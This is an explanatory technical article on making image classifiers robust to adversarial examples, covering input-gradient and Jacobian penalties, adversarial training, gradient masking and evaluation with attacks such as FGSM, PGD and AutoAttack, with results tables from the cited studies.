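# Training classifiers to have flatter decision surfaces: gradient penalties, smoothness-aware losses and adversarial training

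## Slope, curvature and decision boundaries: what flattening a classifier means

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "truck". Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary inputs. Yet for almost any image that a network trained in the standard way gets right, a change too small for a person to notice can make the network give a different answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013. Since then, it has been a security concern wherever someone has a motive to fool a model, and researchers have also used it to study what networks learn.

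One family of remedies changes training so that the model's loss or output varies less around each example, or at least varies more linearly. If the surface is flat near an example, a small change to the input should not cause an error. Whether this holds depends on which surface is flat and over how large a region, and confirming it requires a thorough search for errors.

### Logits, loss and the decision boundary

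An image classifier takes an input x, a long list of pixel values, and computes a raw score, or logit, z_k for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_c exp(z_c), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Training usually lowers the cross-entropy loss, ℓ = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the correct class has a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

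The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie. An input's distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that moves it there. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) uses the average of this distance over the data as one measure of robustness. The size of a change is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest amount by which any pixel value changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. A perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make in the chosen norm. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

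Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget, which means those inputs must also lie further than ε from the boundary. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack, an algorithm that searches for an error within the budget, and count the inputs for which it finds none. Because the search can miss errors, the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a reported figure means little without the name of the attack and the budget.

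### Three things that people call flat

Flatness here always refers to the loss ℓ(x) as a function of the input x, with the weights held fixed. A separate literature on "flat minima" covers how the loss changes with the weights when the data are fixed. A model can be flat in that sense even if its loss rises steeply as a pixel changes.

The slope of the loss landscape is the input gradient, ∇ℓ(x), which has one component per pixel value. A small input gradient means that an infinitesimal change to the image barely changes the loss. Loss curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the input changes, and the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measure it. A tilted plane has a slope but no curvature. Some training methods encourage the loss to behave like such a plane near x, so that its value and gradient at x predict it well nearby. This property is called local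 linearity. Boundary curvature is how far the decision boundary departs from a flat sheet.

Even very simple models can be flat in one of these senses and not in another. A two-class linear classifier has a straight boundary, but its cross-entropy loss is curved because the loss is a curved function of the score. A two-class model with the single logit c(1 − ‖x‖²), where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the input, has a spherical boundary of radius 1 for any positive c. As c shrinks towards zero, the gradient and curvature of the loss inside that sphere also shrink towards zero, but the boundary does not move.

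The connection is looser in trained networks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the loss landscape of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes. Most eigenvalues of the Hessian are near zero and a few are large. In a version of the network trained on adversarial examples, the large ones are much smaller. They also report that an attacker tends to succeed in the strongly curved directions. They caution in a footnote, though, that how easily an attacker can fool the model at a given input depends on the distance to the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. The correlation is a good reason to try flattening the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular flattening method will move the boundary farther from the inputs.

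### How much damage a small change can do

For a small change δ, the loss at x + δ is approximately ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x). An attacker wants to make the second term as large as possible using a δ whose norm is at most ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel can be set independently, so the best choice moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient component. This increases the loss by about ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its components. Under the ℓ2 norm, the best change points along the gradient, and the loss increases by about ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm.

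Both are instances of one rule, which Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state as a lemma. To first order,

worst loss within budget ≈ ℓ(x) + ε ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm of the budget. The q-norm is called the dual norm. The formula explains why so many methods penalise the size of the input gradient, and why the norm in the penalty ought to match the attack that the developer has in mind.

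The effect of a perturbation on the loss depends heavily on its direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 values. Suppose that every component of the input gradient has size 0.01 and that each value can change by up to 8/255. The worst case adds 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, to the loss. If the loss started at 0.1, the probability of the correct class would drop from about 90% to about 35%. If the attacker made changes of the same size but chose their signs by coin toss, most of the contributions would cancel. The typical size of the sum would grow only with the square root of the number of values, giving √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.02.

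In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the combined effect of small changes to many inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, a worst-case change of ε to each input shifts the score by εmn, which can be large even when ε is negligible. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. Training on random noise made little difference. A network without any defence misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial handwritten digits, and networks trained with random noise on each pixel misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

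Developers usually initialise larger layers with smaller weights to keep the signal at a steady scale, so a typical component of the input gradient shrinks roughly like 1/√d as the number of inputs d grows. The gradient's ℓ1 norm sums the absolute values of d such components, so it grows roughly like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a wide class of freshly initialised networks, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training but weakened under stronger regularisation.

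A first-order estimate may be inaccurate at the budgets people actually use, because it omits the next term in the expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. In the CIFAR-10 example, the worst-case δ has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so a curvature of 0.64 along that direction would add another 0.96, doubling the first-order estimate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that higher-order terms may dominate for finite changes, but report that the first-order term dominated in their experiments. However, a network built from rectified linear units consists of linear pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces, with more creases along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does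 rule out the literal version, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. But the network could still be close to linear along a path that crosses many creases, since counting creases does not measure how sharp they are.

### Why a small gradient proves nothing alone

*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) concludes from the first-order estimate that images with larger loss gradients are more vulnerable to gradient attacks. However, a model with smaller gradients is not necessarily more robust than another model, as a linear example shows.

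Suppose a two-class classifier has a single logit z = w·x + b, where the weight vector w has length 1, and a given input has z = 2. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), the boundary is at z = 0, and the input's Euclidean distance to it is z divided by the length of w, which is 2. If w and b are multiplied by a positive constant k, every input keeps its class because the sign of z doesn't change, but the loss and its slope and curvature can change a great deal.

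| Scale k | Logit | Loss | Gradient norm | Largest loss curvature | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |

Multiplying the weights by ten cuts the gradient norm at that input by a factor of several million and nearly eliminates the curvature there, but the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. The loss is now almost flat around the input and rises steeply near the boundary, where the gradient norm is 5 instead of 0.5. A step of length 2.1 directly towards the boundary takes the logit from 20 to −1 and the loss to 1.31, whereas the first-order estimate, based only on the slope at the input, is an increase of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing the weights by ten also lowers the gradient, though by much less, and raises the loss.

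Training can easily satisfy a penalty on the input gradient by making predictions more confident or less confident, without moving the decision boundary. To be useful, flatness has to hold across the whole perturbation budget ε. An input cannot cross into the wrong class until the probability of its correct class falls to one half or below, where the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. If the gradient's dual norm stays below some G everywhere within the budget, the loss can rise by at most εG, so an input is safe if its loss plus εG is under 0.69. Measuring the gradient only at the example itself is not enough to establish G. Certified methods, which come later, rest on a related bound on the slope of the logits.

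Defensive distillation, an early defence against adversarial examples, trains one network with softened probabilities and then trains a second to reproduce them, which makes the second network smoother. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, class it as a smoothness regulariser and note that it is well known to be ineffective against such examples. Their analysis separates two effects of adversarial training, which trains on inputs perturbed to raise the loss. To first order, the ordinary loss term orients the decision boundary and a gradient term smooths the surface around the data, so a method can smooth the surface considerably and still leave the boundary badly placed.

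### How attacks use the gradient

If slopes and curvatures can mislead, the remaining option is to look for errors directly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, turns the ℓ∞ estimate into an attack with a single step:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ℓ(x))

For two-class logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the worst possible change within the budget, because the loss depends on x only through one linear score. On one such model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network, FGSM only approximates the worst change, and the approximation fails when the gradient changes direction partway along the step.

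Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and measures the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ℓ(xᵗ)))

where α is the step size and Π projects the result back into the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. The attack usually begins at a random point within the budget, and the tester can restart it from several such points and keep the worst result. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the normalised gradient instead of its sign.

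Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the end points were far apart. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find much higher maxima than PGD, so they trained networks on PGD examples. They acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out an isolated, much higher maximum that gradient methods rarely reach.

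The conjecture also assumes that an attack can find errors within the budget by following the gradient. When such errors exist but following the gradient fails to find them, the problem is called gradient masking. The scaled linear model comes close to this. In exact arithmetic, the sign of its gradient is still correct, so FGSM would work. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, a probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to exactly 1, and a gradient computed from that probability is exactly zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow.

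Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust to attackers with full access to the model. The paper found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits on the attacker set in each defence's paper.

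They reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design breaks the gradient, for example by including a step that has no derivative, randomness at test time or a very long chain of computation. A network can also learn to mask its gradients. For smoothness training, this is the more likely problem, because training with a penalty or a weak attack favours any solution that lowers the measured loss, including one that only makes the local gradient less useful for finding attacks.

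Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence may be obfuscating its gradients. If one-step attacks beat iterative ones, the iterative attack is probably getting stuck. If attacks without access to gradients beat attacks with it, or if random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss, the gradients are a poor guide to the classifier's errors. An attack allowed perturbations of any size should succeed every time, and allowing larger perturbations should never make it less successful. These checks are useful for spotting problems, but researchers began to treat passing all of them as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this habit because the checks do not cover every case of obfuscation.

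### Why AutoAttack became the common test

Before 2020, teams usually chose the settings for the attacks on their own defences, and a badly chosen step size could make a weak model look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. An input counts as robust only if none of the four makes the model misclassify it.

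Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with a large step of 2ε, monitors progress at set checkpoints, and halves the step and returns to the best point so far when progress stalls. One version maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other maximises the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, whose basic form is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

with z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, so the loss cannot be flattened by scaling. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, also aims at nine classes. Square Attack is a random search that sees only the model's output scores and uses no gradient, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

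The value of the mixture is clearest on individual models. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Mądry and colleagues trained their network on PGD examples. Atzmon and colleagues trained theirs with controlled level sets, which act on the position of the boundary. Pang and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss, and Xiao and colleagues used an activation function that makes the network discontinuous.

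| Training method | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Controlled level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Replacement loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Discontinuous activation | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

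The level-set network is a full-scale case of the scaling example. Its logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient is zero in almost every coordinate, and an attack on that loss finds hardly any errors. Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, and ordinary PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, close to the final figure, so they had evidently not relied on the cross-entropy attack alone. The discrepancy was much worse for the network with the replacement loss, whose robust accuracy appeared to be 89% under one attack but was zero under another. On the discontinuous network, FAB found no errors, and the search without gradients did best.

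AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The PGD-trained network lost only three points, which is much of the reason adversarial training kept its standing when many rival defenses did not.

Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard excludes models with zero gradients, randomness at test time or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because no standard attack had proved reliable on them. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, and reports them when they find more errors than AutoAttack. AutoAttack was meant as the minimum test that a new defence should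 survive. A model's accuracy under it is still only an upper bound on the model's robustness, though one that is harder to lower than a bound from a weaker attack.

A different criticism is that the test is too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong because it allows changes so conspicuous that even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all of them. This matters to someone deciding how to protect a deployed system, who could put a detector in front of the classifier. It matters less for comparing training methods, which is meant to establish whether a method has removed the errors within a stated budget or only made them harder to find.

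## Penalising input gradients in small networks

The idea of penalising the input gradient is about twenty years older than the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. In 1991 and 1992, Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed double backpropagation, a training method that adds a term proportional to the squared length of the input gradient. They wanted better accuracy on new data, on the reasoning that a network that reacts less to slight changes in its input should generalise better. With the cross-entropy loss, the objective for one training example is

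ℓ(x) + λ ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and LeCun used a squared-error loss, but the penalty has the same form.

### Why the penalty needs a gradient of a gradient

Training updates the weights using the derivative of the objective with respect to them. The penalty already contains the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, so training needs the mixed second derivatives ∂²ℓ/∂w∂x. In practice, the software computes the input gradient in one backward pass, records every operation in that pass, and then runs a second backward pass through the record to get the gradient with respect to the weights. This avoids writing out the full matrix of second derivatives, but the software has to store and process a much larger computation.

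Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that training with an input gradient penalty took slightly more than twice as long per batch as normal training. Adversarial training with FGSM took closer to three times as long. They also warn that penalised networks may need more batches to converge, and that some software did not support second derivatives for every operation.

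As the scaled linear classifier showed, training can shrink the input gradient just by making predictions more confident, without moving the boundary. With any number of classes, the input gradient is

∇ℓ(x) = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇z_k(x)

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is almost certain of the correct answer, every factor p_k − y_k is close to zero. The loss gradient then nearly vanishes even if the logits themselves are steep. This is saturation, and a penalty on the loss gradient can't tell it apart from real insensitivity to the input.

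### Noise and one-step attacks as gradient penalties

Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that training on randomly perturbed inputs has a similar effect to penalising the gradient. Suppose the training program adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The first-order change in the loss averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. The second-order change averages to σ²/2 times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. For a squared-error loss ½(f(x) − y)², this sum is ‖∇f(x)‖² plus a term proportional to the error f(x) − y. The error term averages out if the model fits the data well, so training with noise penalises the squared gradient of the model's output.

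With adversarial perturbations, the first-order term no longer cancels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider training on the average of the clean loss and the loss after a one-step attack. By the dual-norm estimate, the attack adds about ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q to the loss, so

½ [ℓ(x) + ℓ(x + δ)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (ε/2) ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q

FGSM training thus approximately penalises the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and training on one-step ℓ2 attacks approximately penalises its ℓ2 norm. Their experiments supported this correspondence, which also suggests why random noise helped Goodfellow and colleagues so little. For small perturbations, the effect of noise on the training loss scales with σ², while the effect of an attack scales with ε and so shrinks more slowly.

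Double backpropagation squares the gradient norm, unlike one-step training. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the squared version from a different model of the attacker. They subtract ‖v‖²/(2δ) from the attacker's gain instead of setting a hard limit on the perturbation v, and δ controls how quickly this term grows. If the loss is linear, the attacker's best net gain is the squared penalty (δ/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q². If the loss is curved, the penalty keeps this form but has a larger coefficient, as long as δ is small enough. Their proof requires a loss with continuous second derivatives, which the rectified linear networks in their main experiments do not have.

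The penalty has to counter more damage on larger images, because the first-order damage from a fixed change per pixel grows roughly like √d in a freshly initialised network with d inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that this holds for every ℓp norm, not only ℓ∞. The perturbation's ℓp norm grows like d^(1/p), and the gradient's dual norm grows like d^(1/q) times the size of a typical component. Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, the damage is always proportional to d times that size.

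A handwritten MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and an ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 has 150,528. For a freshly initialised network, the first-order damage would therefore be about twice as large on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, and seven times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Other researchers have attributed the effect of dimension to the data, assuming that images are spread fairly evenly over the space of possible inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and that higher resolution ought to make classification easier, so they attribute the effect to the networks. In their experiments, sufficiently strong regularisation removed the dependence on dimension.

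### Ross and Doshi-Velez's tests

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation as a defence on three datasets of small images, MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in various typefaces). Their network had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. They compared the network trained with double backpropagation with an undefended network, a defensively distilled one, and one trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST's 0-to-1 pixel scale.

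They used FGSM, a targeted version of it that pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes the most influential pixels one or two at a time. They ran the targeted attack both in a single step and iteratively. They did not use PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error. They tested the FGSM and single-step targeted examples on every network, including networks the examples were not generated for.

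The penalised networks did best against adversarial examples made for other networks. The FGSM-trained networks were sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the value used in training, but the penalised ones generally did better at larger budgets. On SVHN, combining both methods gave the best results against direct attacks and most transferred ones.

However, the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks computed from their own gradients. Those attacks also transferred to every other network in the comparison, including the one with both defences. An attacker without access to a penalised network could therefore train a similar one and use it to generate attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose λ in a way that favoured the setting in which the method did well. Among the values that kept clean accuracy at or above 97% of the normal level, they picked the one with the best validation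 accuracy on transferred FGSM examples.

They stopped reporting accuracy for JSMA and the iterative targeted attack because many of the altered images had begun to look like the target class. Instead, they showed 11 people 30 images each and asked what the images most plausibly depicted. On MNIST, participants chose the attacker's target for 16.4% of the images made to fool the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for the undefended network and none for the distilled one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%.

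If an image really has become a different digit, it makes little sense to count the network's changed answer as an error. The study suggests that the penalty changed the network's decision boundaries, since fooling the network sometimes required a meaningful change to the image. But the sample was small, and the networks were trained with a related penalty and for less time than those in the accuracy tests. The study also left out adversarially trained networks, so it could not show that the effect was specific to gradient penalties.

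### How defensive distillation hid its gradients

Defensive distillation failed because only a change of scale between training and testing made its gradients small. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, who introduced it in 2016, trained both the first network and its copy with the logits divided by a large "temperature" T before the softmax, then set T back to 1 at test time.

Returning the temperature to 1 multiplies the softmax's inputs by T. Suppose the correct logit exceeds a wrong one by 4 after division by T = 50. The wrong class then has about 1.8% of the correct class's probability. At a temperature of 1, the logits differ by 200 and the ratio of the probabilities falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The factors p_k − y_k therefore round to zero, and so does the gradient of the loss.

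Ross and Doshi-Velez observed that, on MNIST and notMNIST, FGSM usually returned the distilled network's images unchanged because the gradient it needed was zero. The network appeared very robust until they tested it on adversarial examples made for another network. The targeted attack also worked, because it uses the loss for a wrong class. When the network is certain of its answer, the gradient of that loss is the difference between the gradients of the predicted and target logits, which is not small.

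Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2016 that defensive distillation failed against stronger attacks. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) reproduced the problem with a temperature of T = 100. The distilled network resisted FGSM and PGD attacks computed at a temperature of 1 but was fragile against those computed at 100. Changing the temperature rescales the logits without changing any prediction, so the decision boundary was the same in both cases.

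Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised networks did not rely on this kind of saturation. They gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than the undefended networks did, and their gradients were similar in size for the correct label and a wrong target. Saturation would also have satisfied the penalty, but training at these settings produced less confident networks.

### Penalising the logits instead of the loss

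One way to rule out saturation is to penalise the logits' own gradients. The penalty is the squared Frobenius norm ‖J(x)‖_F², the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J(x), whose rows are the gradients ∇z_k(x) for each class. Scaling up the logits to make the predictions more confident increases this penalty. Scaling them down reduces it, but the cross-entropy loss counteracts this because it falls as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows.

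Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, relate the two quantities to the distance from the boundary. To first order, the Euclidean distance d* from a correctly classified input to the nearest error satisfies

d* ≥ min_k (z_y − z_k) / (√2 ‖J(x)‖_F)

where the minimum is over the wrong classes. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so the estimate stays the same. It is still only an estimate, because it assumes that the gradients at x hold all the way to the boundary.

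They first trained the network to high accuracy, then added the penalty in a second phase, which worked better than using it from the start. Their main test was DeepFool, an attack that approximates the nearby decision boundaries as flat, steps towards the closest one, and repeats until the prediction changes. The table gives the average size of the change DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's Euclidean length.

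| Training method | MNIST clean accuracy (%) | MNIST change needed (%) | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 change needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08 | 20.67 | 88.79 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03 | 22.38 | 88.88 | 1.23 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25 | 23.43 | 88.56 | 1.43 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44 | 34.24 | 89.16 | 3.42 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00 | 36.29 | 88.49 | 6.03 |

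On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance to the decision boundary, as measured by DeepFool, without reducing clean accuracy. The comparison with adversarial training is weak, since the version used barely changed that distance. The experiments also included FGSM and JSMA, and on MNIST the Jacobian penalty did worse than the loss-gradient penalty against JSMA. They did not include PGD or an attack without gradients. DeepFool also follows gradients, so it may overestimate the shortest distance to the boundary.

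Jakubovitz and Giryes also argue that the penalty makes the decision boundary less positively curved. They approximate the Hessian of each logit by the outer product of its gradient with itself, then bound the boundary's curvature by a multiple of ‖J(x)‖_F². This approximation is doubtful for a network of rectified linear units, whose logits have a Hessian of zero almost everywhere. Scaling down the logits also shrinks the bound, even though it leaves the boundary's shape unchanged. The evidence that the penalty increases the distance to the boundary is better than the evidence that it flattens the boundary.

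Computing the Jacobian exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random unit vector v, with one entry per class, and computing the input gradient of the single number v·z(x). For C classes, C times the squared length of that gradient equals ‖J(x)‖_F² on average. One random vector per image was enough in their experiments because the errors partly cancel across a batch. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to twice as long on CIFAR-10.

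In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori had used the same shortcut to improve clean accuracy, and found that penalising the logits worked somewhat better than penalising the probabilities. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes a variant that draws the random vector in input space and computes its estimate from a forward pass.

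On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty reduced the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at about 99%. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the norm to 4.6. In plots of random two-dimensional slices through the input space, weight decay smoothed the decision boundaries without necessarily moving them away from the data, while the Jacobian penalty moved them outwards.

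The penalised network did better than one trained on FGSM examples, both against PGD at budgets up to 32/255 and against the Carlini–Wagner attack. However, the FGSM examples had budgets of at most 0.01, less than a tenth of the largest PGD budget, so the baseline had not been trained on perturbations as large as those in the strongest PGD tests.

*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) compares a penalty on the slopes of individual layers with five alternatives in 960 training runs. Average accuracy was 76.27% without regularisation, 76.36% with a loss-gradient penalty and 76.70% with the layer-slope penalty. The experiments covered clean data, wrong labels and random noise but no adversarial attacks, and Martnishn cautions against extending the results to them.

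### Finlay and Oberman's finite differences

Finlay and Oberman set out to make gradient penalties cheap enough for large networks and to test them more thoroughly. They replaced the exact gradient with a finite difference. The training program computes the input gradient, normalises it to get a direction d, and then treats d as a constant. It takes a small step h along d and uses

‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂² ≈ [(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h]²

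as the penalty. Because d is constant, the weights need only an ordinary backward pass. For ℓ∞ attacks, d is the sign of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives a scaled version of the squared ℓ1 penalty. The method was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

They also derived a condition under which an individual image is safe. Let m(x) be the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class, so that m is negative when the classifier is right. Let ω(ε) be the most by which m can exceed its linear prediction after a change of size up to ε, taken over all images. No change within the budget can cause an error if

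−m(x) ≥ ε ‖∇m(x)‖_q + ω(ε)

An image is therefore robust only if its margin is large, its gradient is small, and the linear approximation is accurate throughout the perturbation budget. Defensive distillation fails to meet these conditions when the temperature is very high, because the outputs become nearly equal and the margin disappears, or very low, because the function jumps at the decision boundary.

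If ω were known, meeting the condition would prove that an image is safe. Finlay and Oberman estimated ω by sampling large values and fitting a statistical distribution to them, so they call their bounds heuristic. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ attacks, with error rates converted to accuracy. The column before training time shows the share of images that are safe according to the estimated bound.

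| Training method | Clean (%) | Under attack, 2/255 (%) | Under attack, 8/255 (%) | Estimated safe, 8/255 (%) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 0 | 2.06 |
| PGD training at 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 0 | 10.82 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 41.68 | 12.10 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 | 0 | 5.22 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 44.70 | 5.15 |

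For the network with the stronger penalty, the bound implies that 44.70% of images are safe at 8/255, but only 41.31% were still correctly classified after the attacks, so the bound was wrong for at least some images. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that this happens because ω is hard to estimate.

The robustness figures are more credible than those of the earlier studies. Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 random images with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the Boundary attack (which uses only the classifier's decisions) and LogBarrier (which does not rely on local gradients alone). For each image, they kept the smallest change that fooled the classifier. PGD found it for most images, but the other attacks did better on a significant portion. They could not use AutoAttack, which did not exist yet. Still, the penalty gave real protection, since accuracy at 8/255 rose from 1% to 41% under attacks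 that gradient masking alone should not have stopped.

The paper's claim that the penalty is competitive with adversarial training is less well supported. The reported gap of about five percentage points matches the penalised network's deficit at 8/255 against the network trained at 2/255. The network trained at 8/255 leads by almost 13 points, though its clean accuracy is seven points lower. The network trained at 2/255 beats the penalised one on clean images and at both attack budgets, although a gap of a point or two on 1,000 images may be chance. The penalty's advantage was that training took less than half as long.

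The penalised network was slightly more robust to ℓ2 attacks than the network trained with PGD at 8/255, with an average distance to the nearest error found of 0.81 compared with 0.74. But the PGD network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the penalised network had lower clean accuracy, about 80% compared with 84%.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman had no adversarially trained network for comparison. Their strongest ℓ2 penalty raised top-five accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 from about 10% to 47%, but accuracy at 8/255 was only 4%. A later ImageNet study obtained much stronger results with smooth activation functions.

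### Why the results stayed mixed

These studies disagree partly because they use different attacks and baselines, but the penalty also has a basic limitation. It measures the slope only at the training images, while an attacker can use any point within the budget around a new image. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* states that the largest gradient at the training images can grossly underestimate the network's Lipschitz constant. Its estimates from gradients at test images were at most 14, whereas the guaranteed upper bounds from the weight matrices were between 10¹² and 10²³, so the true values could lie anywhere between the estimates and the bounds.

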